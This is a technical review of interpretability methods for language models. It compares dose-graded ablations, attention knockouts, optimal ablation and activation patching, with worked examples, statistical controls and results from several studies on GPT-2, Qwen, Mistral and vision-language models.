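*Every Ablation Is a Dose* varies the strength of the intervention to distinguish between these possibilities. In its main task, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classify statements as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, account for 53–57% of the preference for the correct answer.

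Suppose a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$. Forcing the neuron to a value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}.$$

For example, if the neuron's activation is 6 on the statement and 2 on its partner, the doses are:

| Value forced on the neuron | Dose |
|---|---|
| 6, its normal value | 1 |
| 4, the midpoint | 0 |
| 2, the partner's value | −1 |
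| 0, zero ablation | −2 |

A dose of 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and a dose of −1 reverses it. In this example, zero ablation pushes the model toward the wrong verdict more strongly than the partner statement would.

At each dose, the study measures how much a later unit contributes to the right verdict. It replaces the unit's activation with the value it takes on the partner statement under the matching intervention, and records how far the logit difference falls. A negative contribution means that the unit opposes the right verdict. Between doses of −1 and 1, the range that natural inputs produce, the contribution of unit $r$ is roughly

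$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution at a dose of 0 and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight in the study's terms, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an $\text{own}_r$ of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. On the line, its contribution is −2.95 in a normal run, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 at full reversal. The neuron opposes the right verdict throughout, but less strongly as the reversal increases. An experimenter who compared only the normal run with the midpoint would see its contribution rise by more than a logit and might take this for a backup switching on.

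The study examined 81 later units, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. It counted 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays, as following the line. The statistical test behind this count checks only whether the slope differs from zero, not whether the response is linear.

Held-out doses give better evidence about the response's shape. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variance in these held-out measurements, depending on the model. Joining the neighbouring measured points predicted them better, with about a quarter of the lines' squared error (in units of the measurement error). The response is therefore smooth and close to a line, with a small but detectable curve.

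The line often fails outside the natural range. In Mistral-7B, one neuron's contribution on true statements rose by 0.46 as the dose went from 1 to −1, then by 1.70 as it went from −1 to −3. That looks more like a switch than a fixed slope, although no natural input produces such a dose. The line also failed to predict this neuron's contribution at held-out doses.

The study estimates that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons it checked, one in each of three models. This doesn't contradict the much larger share that Rushing and Nanda found, because deleting a component often shortens the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with its partner's doesn't necessarily do so. According to the study, its estimate does not apply to deletion.

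### Can both accounts be right?

The indirect object task allows a more direct comparison. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* replaced the outputs of two name movers in GPT-2 small with their outputs on a sentence in which the names were exchanged. Seven of the ten task-related heads in later layers followed the line, all with negative slopes. The slope was −0.89 for the main negative head and between −0.13 and −0.02 for the other six. By this measure, the release of existing suppression is by far the strongest response.

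Gong and colleagues' measurements give the backups a larger role. When they removed all three name movers, the direct contributions to the logit difference changed as follows:

| Heads | Normal run | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups supplied about half of the recovery, and the remaining heads, which include the negative ones, supplied the rest. As a group, the backups already supported the right name, so their response can't simply be reduced opposition to it. Gupta and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 XL, other components restored more of the loss than reduced suppression did.

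These results are compatible with a standing response if we separate a head's contribution from its slope. A head with an $\text{own}_r$ of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5 contributes nothing at a dose of 1, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 1 at a dose of −1. Such a head can be both a dormant backup and a counterweight, because it contributes nothing in a normal run but responds to the slightest weakening of the signal. The formula in Gong and colleagues' proof behaves this way if $q$ can take values between 0 and 1, since the backup then contributes $(1 - q)w$, which rises linearly as the primary set weakens.

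Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers gradually, which tests this idea. The table shows how much the backups' output grew and how much performance fell when a backup was removed as well (averaged over the eight backups).

| Share of name movers' output removed | Logit difference | Growth in backups' output | Extra loss from removing a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 0% | 0.047 |
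| 25% | 2.50 | 3.8% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 7.7% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 11.4% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 15.0% | 0.104 |

Both measures of the backups rise almost in a straight line as the intervention gets stronger, with no sign of a threshold. This favours a standing response over one that switches on, even though the result comes from the study that calls the backups dormant. But these measures are averages, and they could look just as smooth if each backup switched on at a different strength, or if the same backup switched on at different strengths on different prompts. The lines in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* are also averages, over hundreds of pairs of statements.

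The accounts conflict only over components that do not respond to small losses from the normal state but do respond to larger ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* calls this genuine gating and does not rule it out. The paper says that finding genuine gating in a compensating component would refute its account in that setting.

When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, the direct contribution of head 6 in layer 10 tripled from 0.07 to 0.21. In the dose experiment, the same head's slope was only −0.012, with a standard error of 0.007, so the response could be zero. This contrast could be a sign of gating, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell. Gong and colleagues deleted three name movers and measured direct contributions, while the dose experiment swapped the outputs of two and measured total effects. With different reference values, the dose experiment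 found a reliable slope in all ten heads, including this one.

A decisive experiment would apply the same intervention to the same name movers in small steps, starting close to the normal state, and record this head's response on each prompt separately. A standing response should appear at the first step and grow roughly in proportion to the intervention, while a gated response should stay flat and then rise. The experiment should hold the normalisation scales fixed and include a repeat run with other responding heads frozen, because a third component can bend the response curve. In the dose experiment, the second negative head's response was curved, but it became nearly linear when the researchers also set the main negative head to the matching dose.

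### Joint and graded knockouts

Neither study blocked attention edges, so we can only infer how their results apply to knockouts. Blocking several edges at once can reveal redundant keys within one head. The effects of removing several heads together suggest that blocking edges together can also reveal backups in later layers.

An experimenter can also adapt conditional co-ablation to search for backups with fewer runs than testing every pair. They block a primary set of edges, such as those from the last position to the subject, and measure how much the effect of blocking each other group grows. With 20 candidate groups, this takes 41 knockout runs instead of 190. They can also carry over the matched control, which blocks unrelated edges chosen so that blocking them does similar damage. If the effects of blocking the same candidates grow in the control too, those candidates aren't specific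 backups for the primary set.

In a knockout, growth can also occur because the softmax redistributes the blocked weight. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.6 to the subject and 0.3 to another word. Blocking the subject raises the other word's weight to 0.75, so blocking that word as well will probably do more damage than before, even if no later component responded. Value zeroing leaves the head's weights unchanged, so the search is more reliable if the growth appears with both methods.

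Lowering attention scores in equal steps doesn't block attention evenly, because the effect depends on the starting weight. Subtracting 0.69 from a score cuts a weight of 0.9 by only 9%, but cuts a weight of 0.1 by 47%. Mixing each head's normal output with its output under the knockout, as Floro and Benedetto did, makes the strength of the block easier to control. Each step then applies the same fraction of the knockout's change in every head.

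It also helps to measure the backups as well as the answer. In the table of gradual removal, removing the first quarter lowered the output by 0.08 logits and removing the last quarter lowered it by 0.04, even though the backups' response was nearly linear, so the shape of the output curve alone would not have shown how the backups behaved.

A full block gives only one point on such a curve, and the dose at that point can vary by prompt. Mean ablation already has this problem. In the dose study, its dose averaged near 0 for both name movers, but fell outside the natural range on 40% of sentence pairs for one and 8% for the other. In a knockout, the dose depends on how the softmax redistributes attention. If the experimenter blocks "Mary" in the name movers and their attention moves to a sink with a value near zero, the heads write almost nothing, a dose of roughly 0. If it moves to "John",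 they may copy the wrong name, which is closer to −1. With a slope of −0.89, the main negative head's contribution would rise by about 0.9 logits in the first case and 1.8 in the second, even though the blocked edges are the same.

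## Can a large effect be misleading?

A knockout can also lower the output by damaging the model's computation, even if the blocked edges carried nothing about the answer. The causal mask blocks the same edges throughout training, so heads at "by" could always attend to "Music". When a knockout blocks that edge, later layers may receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

### When does an unusual state do harm?

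Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways of editing a model's internal vectors in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. All three moved the vectors away from the model's normal range. This can happen even when every part of the new vector is normal. Suppose the normal vectors fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Similarly, a knockout can leave the last position with a relation but no subject.

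Grant and colleagues call a change harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For a layer that multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, this includes any change $v$ with $Wv = 0$, since $W(h+v) = Wh$. They call a change pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs don't use. Li and Janson also argue that an unusual state is a problem only if it misleads later layers. The neurons in a layer nearly determine one another's values, so almost any intervention creates a combination the model has never produced.

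Distance from the normal range does not reliably identify the harmful cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models that did nothing on the test prompts but could switch on in unusual states. They then turned the pathways off to find which interventions had produced the expected answer only because of them. Two distance measures identified these cases worse than guessing on one task (AUC 0.21–0.46) and did not score above 0.62 on any task.

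Liu and Chen had more success with a test that forces later neurons back into their ordinary range and measures how much of the answer disappears. An experimenter could adapt this test to a knockout. If the restriction restores the lost answer, abnormal activity probably caused the loss. The test is less reliable when each neuron stays within its range and only their combination is unusual.

### Four readings of a large effect

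Even when the knockout does no damage, a large effect doesn't show that the blocked edge carried the answer. The table lists four possibilities for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| What the blocked edge did | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Carried content | The last position reads "Mary" | Supply another name's value and see whether the answer follows it |
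| Steered later attention | The second "John" attends to the first, which marks the name as repeated | Hold later heads at their normal attention weights and see whether the answer returns |
| Suppressed a token | A head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit | Look at the logits of both names |
| Kept the computation stable | A head attends to a sink | Block unrelated edges and test other tasks |

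Blocking an edge that steers attention can make the name movers copy "John", even though that edge never carried "Mary". Blocking an edge that suppresses a token raises that token's logit, which improves the result if the token is the right answer and worsens it if the token is a wrong one.

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* interprets a rise in the answer's probability as the removal of a competing signal. But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that general damage can also look like an improvement. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 2 and the wrong one has 5, a difference of −3. Damage that halves both logits raises the difference to −1.5, even though it adds no information about the right answer.

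Unusual states can also reverse a component's apparent role. In GPT-2 small, one head in the first layer helps with this task by signalling that a name is repeated. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* corrupted the repeated name with random noise, the head appeared harmful on two of the paper's three measures. The head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, so the result probably reflects the corruption more than the head's normal function.

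### The same fall on different scales

The size of an effect also depends on how the experimenter measures it. If an answer has probability $p$, its log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Log-odds are useful because, if only the answer's logit falls, they fall by the same amount.

| Probability before | Probability after | Relative change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | −50% | −2.40 |
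| 0.02 | 0.01 | −50% | −0.70 |
| 0.999 | 0.9891 | −1% | −2.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.00185 | −91% | −2.40 |

The first two knockouts have the same relative effect, but the first lowers the log-odds more than three times as much. The last two lower the log-odds as much as the first, but their relative effects are −1% and −91%. An average of relative changes is therefore hard to interpret without the starting probabilities.

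Accuracy adds a threshold, since a fall in an answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.45 changes the model's choice only if another answer is now more probable. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that measures with a threshold can hide an important component, or attribute the whole effect to the component that happens to push the answer over the threshold. The logit difference avoids this threshold, but it covers only the answers selected for comparison.

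Checking where the lost probability goes can also help explain a large effect. If "Apple" loses probability to "Sony" and "Google", the model still predicts a company name, and the knockout has disrupted only the choice of company. If the probability goes to punctuation or unrelated words, more of the computation has probably failed. This check is impossible if the experimenter considers only the answer options and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

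### The effect of keeping only correct answers

Many studies keep only the items that the model gets right, since the others contain no correct recall to trace. This makes meaningless changes look harmful. Suppose a model guesses on 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 500 right. A disturbance that flips a random 10% of its answers leaves its accuracy on all 1,000 at about 50%. But if the experimenter tests only the 500 questions it got right, accuracy falls from 100% to about 90%.

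Testing only wrong answers creates the opposite bias, because random changes will correct some of them. *Back to the Question* guards against this by measuring the effect of knockout on both right and wrong answers. If a knockout corrects a much larger share of the wrong answers than the share of right answers it spoils, random changes are an unlikely explanation, although the right answers may also have been harder to change.

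### What does each control rule out?

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Block unrelated edges in the same layers | Any loss of attention in these layers would have this effect |
| Block random edges or heads, many times | Almost any choice would have this effect |
| Apply the same block to a task that doesn't need the information | The model has broken down generally |
| Choose the window on some items and test it on others | The window stood out by chance |
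| Calculate a confidence interval | The result depends on which items were in the sample |

Random controls can overturn a conclusion. *Readout is not Recovery* (2026) ranked connections between components of a vision-language model by their estimated importance for producing image coordinates. It then removed the top-ranked connections on 300 held-out examples. Up to 100 connections, removing them did about as much damage as removing random ones. (These connections join components, not tokens, but the same problem can arise in a knockout.)

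In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) used a broader set of controls. They selected 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by how strongly a question's words attended to the image region they described. Blocking these heads' attention to the image lowered the probability of the right answer on photo questions from 0.995 to 0.883.

Their first control used a photo that showed none of the four answer options. It couldn't reveal general damage because the probability of the designated answer was already close to chance, at 0.217. They replaced it with questions that the model could answer from the text alone. Blocking the selected heads' attention to the image had almost no effect on these. To confirm that this control could detect damage, they also blocked attention to the text. The table shows how much the probability of the right answer fell.

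| Heads | Photo question, image blocked | Text question, text blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 selected heads | 0.112 | 0.645 |
| 100 heads that attend most to the first token | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 100 heads that attend most to text | 0.002 | 0.415 |
| All 96 heads in three layers | 0.005 | 0.232 |
| 400 random heads | 0.010 | 0.776 |

Interfering with most of the comparison groups could do serious damage, but cutting off their access to the image did not. Blocking the 100 heads with the most image attention had no measurable effect either, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to the comparison heads paying little attention to images.

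In another test, each image contained four photographs. Hiding the relevant photograph from the selected heads lowered the right answer's probability by 0.33 more than hiding another photograph of the same size. The largest possible difference was 0.72. Hiding another photograph is a particularly good control because the heads, the question and the number of blocked tokens stay the same.

### How many repeats are enough?

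A single random control can be badly misleading. Kadir and Sonntag also forced heads to attend to a chosen part of the image and measured how far the answer followed. Random sets of heads from the same layers as the selected heads scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing the selected heads with just one of these sets could have supported almost any conclusion.

If $b$ of $R$ random controls have an effect at least as large as the selected edges, the p-value is

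$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

With 20 controls, $p$ can't be lower than $1/21 \approx 0.048$. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads, and their correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, so no result could have remained significant. They therefore used 250 controls for the two strongest sets. No control matched the effect of the selected heads, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.048.

A well-known brain-imaging experiment also illustrates the problem of multiple testing. Researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts this experiment and warns that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

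Searching for the best knockout window creates a similar risk. Suppose none of 40 independent windows has a real effect, but the measurements have random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The largest measured drop will average about 6.5 points. On new items, that window should show an effect of about zero.

*Back to the Question* calculated confidence intervals by resampling its questions 10,000 times and recalculating its result on each sample. Ten prompts about the same fact aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, so they have to be resampled together.

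### A worked example

Floro and Benedetto's study of cultural binding combines several of these controls. They blocked the associated identity from attending to the cultural item in the heads they had selected and, as a control, blocked the unrelated identity in the same heads. They also blocked the associated identity in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, repeating this 100 times for each instruction-tuned model.

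| Instruction-tuned model | Associated identity | Unrelated identity | Random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5% | +5.8% | −0.2 ± 1.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2% | +5.6% | +0.2 ± 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4% | +5.9% | 0.0 ± 0.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −12.3% | +5.3% | −0.2 ± 0.8% |

The figures are changes in binding strength. None of the 400 random trials had as large an effect as knocking out the selected heads in the same model. That knockout changed accuracy on culturally neutral questions by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, so the models had not broken down generally.

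Floro and Benedetto had 847 pairs of prompts but only 66 cultural items, so they averaged the results for each item before testing significance. If all the pairs for an item had behaved identically, treating them as independent would have made the confidence intervals about 3.6 times too narrow.

They corrected for testing several models with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

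$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the accepted share of false discoveries. The results with ranks 1 to $k$ count as significant. With eight tests and $q = 0.05$, the smallest p-value has a limit of 0.00625 and the largest a limit of 0.05. The fall from blocking the associated identity remained significant in all eight models, including the base versions.

Floro and Benedetto chose heads that distinguish associated from unrelated identities and then tested them on the same distinction, which they acknowledge is partly circular. Random heads may give the item very little attention, so blocking them may barely disturb the model. The control with the unrelated identity is stronger because it uses the same heads. But the associated identity probably attends more to the item, since they selected the heads partly for this kind of difference. Matching the edges by attention weight would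 remove this difference.

They also applied half of the knockout's change to the heads' outputs. In the instruction-tuned models, binding strength fell by 5–9%, at most about half as much as under the full knockout. This is evidence against a sudden breakdown that occurs only when the edges are completely blocked. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) found a related sign of failure in models given corrupted text. When a model failed to recover the right answer, its output changed much less linearly as its internal state moved towards the corrupted one.

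### Can damage still explain the result?

A large effect from blocking specific edges is hard to attribute to general damage if blocking comparable edges in the same layers has little effect and the model still performs well on other tasks. Kadir and Sonntag's evidence is especially strong on this point because their controls included heads that could do serious damage when blocked.

Liu and Chen's tests of unmodified models give some further support. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. However, these interventions aimed to produce a new answer, not remove an existing one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one method on one task, after the researchers blocked that method from using the main directions that carry the information.

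Control knockouts with little effect don't rule out damage specific to the blocked edges. If a name mover can't attend to "Mary", it may copy "John" instead, so the model loses evidence for the right name and gains evidence for the wrong one. Blocking attention to an unrelated word wouldn't have this effect. *VLA-Trace* suggests that such misleading input can matter, since blocking more edges in its robot experiments restored much of the robot's success.

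### Can a softer replacement help?

To keep misleading input to a minimum, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that damages the model least. They call this optimal ablation, and the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X,a),\,M(X))\big],$$

where $M(X)$ is the normal output on input $X$, $M(X,a)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement only averages the losses of different constants, and that average can't be lower than the loss of the best one.

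Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely answers and relies entirely on one component. Without that component's information, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output from an input with the other answer, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

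Researchers have to search for the constant numerically. The recipe in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's average output and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate validation items no longer improves. Li and Janson acknowledge that the best constant may activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, which would make the component look less important than it is.

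Their version for edges concerns connections between components, not between tokens. For an attention edge, the simplest equivalent is to keep the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and replace the value vector $v_j$ only for query position $i$. The table shows this for the edge from "by" to "Music" in the three-token example, using invented replacement values.

| Intervention | Value used for "Music" | Head's weighted sum |
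|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | (2.09, 0.58) |
| Knockout | None | (0.27, 1.73) |
| Mean value over many prompts | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.09, 0.91) |
| Value from another prompt | (1, 2) | (0.76, 1.91) |
| Optimal value | Learned constant | Depends on the constant |

These replacements don't amplify the other words, but they also don't remove all the information the head gets from "Music". The weight of 0.67 and the weights on the other two words still depend on the key at "Music", and attention weights can themselves carry information, as the addition example with the carry showed. A knockout also removes the key from the softmax, so it cuts the edge more completely but disturbs the rest of the head more.

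Li and Janson's Optimal Constant Attention lens comes closest to a soft knockout. From a chosen layer onwards, it replaces the whole output of each attention layer at the last position with a learned constant. No further information from earlier tokens can reach that position, but its MLPs still run. In GPT-2 XL, the loss fell below 0.01 when the replacement began after about layer 35 of 48, so by then the last position held nearly all the information needed for the model's prediction. The method can't show which earlier token supplied that information, because it replaces the contributions of all tokens together.

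## How does activation patching compare?

Activation patching copies an internal state from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how the output changes. A knockout blocks information that a position would normally receive, whereas a patch replaces it with what the model computed for a different text. Experimenters use both methods to locate the same behaviour, but the results can differ greatly even when both work as intended.

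### The procedure

Take the clean prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple", and the corrupted prompt "Whole Foods is owned by", which it completes with "Amazon". The words line up, so each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its internal states.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
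3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one state with its stored counterpart. For example, the residual stream at "Foods" after layer 10 becomes the one from "Music".
4. Calculate how much of the clean output has returned, then repeat the last two steps for other layers and positions.

If $\text{LD}$ is the logit of "Apple" minus the logit of "Amazon", the restoration score in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* is

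$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The patch restored 4 of the 5 points between the corrupted and clean runs, so the score is 0.8. A score of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. Scores above 1 or below 0 are possible.

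The experimenter can also copy a corrupted state into the clean run and measure the damage. Papers often call this noising, and call the reverse, copying a clean state into the corrupted run, denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda use denoising to test whether a state is sufficient for a behaviour, and noising to test whether it is necessary. Noising is closer to a knockout, because both disrupt a normal run.

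Restoring a state also restores the contribution of every earlier step that the model used to compute it. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output repairs the answer, but restoring only the head's output or either word's embedding does not, so restoring finds a point that the whole signal passes through. Corrupting any of these four activations breaks the answer, so corruption finds each step that the signal needs.

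### What both prompts share

Patching tests which states carry the difference between two inputs, while a knockout tests which transfers the output depends on, including transfers of content that both inputs share. In the example above, both prompts contain "is owned by", so patching can't show how the model uses the relation. Blocking attention from "by" to "owned" can show this with only one prompt. Tracing the relation with patching would require a different pair, such as "Whole Foods is owned by" and "Whole Foods is based in".

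Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can find components that distinguish the two leaders, but not components that make the model answer with a country. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this selectivity an advantage over ablation, which can damage how a model handles the language, the topic and the question all at once.

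Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, measured how much the choice of prompts matters. They replaced the output of one component at the last position of a factual prompt with its output on another prompt. If $Y$ is the normal logit difference and $Y'$ the difference after the swap, their measure of the effect is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y')^2\big]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

The table gives the results for two components of GPT-2 small, with layers counted from zero.

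| What the two prompts had in common | MLP in layer 0 | Attention in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither subject nor relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| The same subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| The same relation | 0.081 | Little change |

The early MLP therefore seems to carry information about the relation, and the later attention layer information about the subject. The MLP result may be less surprising than it looks, because prompts with the same relation often end in the same word, and an early MLP's output depends heavily on the word at its own position.

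Guo and colleagues also compared swapping each output with setting it to zero. For the early MLP, swapping had 2.3 times the effect of zeroing. When its output was replaced with one from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival, "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions for "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". Wrong content can thus do more harm than missing content. This MLP ranked between 9th and 13th of 24 components on three standard importance measures, including zero ablation, but first on the gap between swapping and zeroing. A knockout doesn't supply content from another prompt, so it may also understate how much a component's content matters.

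### Choosing the corruption and the measure

Some studies create the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, so they don't need a second prompt of the same length. Zhang and Nanda compared this method to swapping in similar tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

One experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts restored groups of adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. When noise was used to corrupt the prompts, the restoration effect had a clear peak around layer 16. Across different group sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with replaced tokens. In some arithmetic tasks, however, the effects were more concentrated with replaced tokens.

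Noise also disturbs the mechanism under study. On clean sentences in the indirect object task, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. With a replaced token, they kept this pattern but attended to the other name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. This difference also affected the restoration score. Restoring the value vectors of the heads that steer the name movers scored 1.04 with replaced tokens, but only 0.49 with noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing tokens where possible.

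Which token is corrupted also matters. When only the repeated name was corrupted, patching detected at most one of the three name movers. When the first two names were corrupted instead, almost every version of the method detected all three. An experimenter who tried only the first corruption could have missed heads that write the answer.

Probability is a poor measure for detecting negative heads, which make the right answer less likely. After Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a negative head could lower it by at most 0.03. As a result, their test missed one of the two known negative heads. With three unrelated names, the probability was only 0.0005 and the test missed both, although the logit difference still detected them.

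As with knockouts, patching a window of layers can have an effect that patching its individual layers does not. In one comparison, restoring 3, 5 or 10 MLP layers together gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may do part of the computation jointly, or the wider patch may keep corrupted information from entering between them. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and widening the window only if the single-layer effects are small. They tested only restoring clean states in a corrupted run, so their results don't show how corruption methods compare for patching corrupted states into a clean run.

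### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose information about the company can reach the readout position by routes A and B. In one circuit, either route alone is enough for the right answer, while in the other, the model needs both. The table assumes that a corrupted route carries no useful information.

| Experiment | Either route is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | Right | Right |
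| Clean run, A blocked | Right | Wrong |
| Clean run, A and B blocked | Wrong | Wrong |
| Clean run, A corrupted | Right | Wrong |
| Corrupted run | Wrong | Wrong |
| Corrupted run, A restored | Right | Wrong |
| Corrupted run, A and B restored | Right | Right |

If either of two routes, A and B, is enough to produce the correct answer, blocking A has no effect because B still works, but restoring A in a corrupted run recovers the answer. If the model needs both routes, blocking A breaks the answer, but restoring only A has no effect because B is still corrupted. An experimenter who tests one route at a time would therefore miss both routes in the first circuit with knockout alone, and both in the second with restoration alone.

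*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a trained model that seems to have two routes for one of its copying tasks, each sufficient on its own. Other evidence had suggested that the task bypassed the attention in the model's second block, but restoring the keys and values there brought accuracy back to normal. That attention layer could therefore do the task, even if the model usually did it another way. A version trained on a balanced curriculum lacked this redundancy.

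In real models, a corrupted route usually carries information about the other prompt. If route A carries "Apple" and route B carries "Amazon", the model's answer depends on which signal is stronger, so simple logic no longer predicts it.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, extend the comparison to effects of any size. Let $Y_{\text{clean}}$ and $Y_{\text{corr}}$ be the outputs of the two runs, $Y_{\text{corr}+A}$ the output of the corrupted run with A restored, and $Y_{\text{clean}-A}$ the output of the clean run with A corrupted. They define the interaction as

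$$I = \underbrace{(Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{clean}-A})}_{\text{effect of corrupting}} - \underbrace{(Y_{\text{corr}+A} - Y_{\text{corr}})}_{\text{effect of restoring}}.$$

If we count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1 when either route is enough, and 1 − 0 = 1 when the model needs both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction is zero if the rest of the network adds A's effect to the effect of everything that bypasses A. Otherwise, its size can grow with the distance between the clean and corrupted states.

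On the indirect object task, the effects of patching GPT-2 small's heads in the two directions had a rank correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted sentence exchanged the names. The correlation fell to 0.509 when the corrupted sentence contained three unrelated names, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15.

When the corrupted sentence used unrelated names, restoring one of the name movers raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Corrupting the same head lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. The nine heads that detect the repeated name or support its detection showed the opposite pattern. All nine were among the 26 most important heads when ranked by corrupting, but only one was when ranked by restoring. Restoring such a head probably does little because the corrupted sentence doesn't contain the right name for later heads to copy.

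A negative interaction doesn't identify the alternative route. Four backup heads that resemble name movers all had negative interactions, but corrupting the name movers as well changed the effect of three of these backup heads by at most 0.02. The alternative route for those three must be elsewhere in the network.

Effects can also shrink as the intervention grows. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Without the circuit, the other heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, so corrupting them too offset part of the drop. The robot experiments in *VLA-Trace* likewise showed that blocking more edges in a knockout doesn't always do more damage.

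### A theorem on patching and ablation

Patching and ablation can disagree even in a network where no component responds to any other. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved this for a simplified model that makes a yes/no decision. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each component adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by an amount that depends on the input.
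- Deleting a component does not change what the rest of the network computes.
- The decision depends only on whether a linear function of the residual stream is positive or negative.

If component $i$ adds $c_i(x)$ to this decision score on input $x$, the total score is

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i c_i(x),$$

where $s_0$ is the contribution of everything else. Take two inputs, $A$ with a positive score and $B$ with a negative one. Patching component $i$ from $A$ into the run on $B$ changes the score by

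$$c_i(A) - c_i(B),$$

while deleting the component from the run on $B$ changes it by

$$-c_i(B).$$

Patching therefore measures how the component's contribution differs between the two inputs, while deletion measures its full contribution to one of them. Either measurement can be larger than the other.

Khemais proved that patching any one component can flip a decision that deleting any one component leaves unchanged. The table gives an example with two components and $s_0 = 0$.

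| Run | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Input B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
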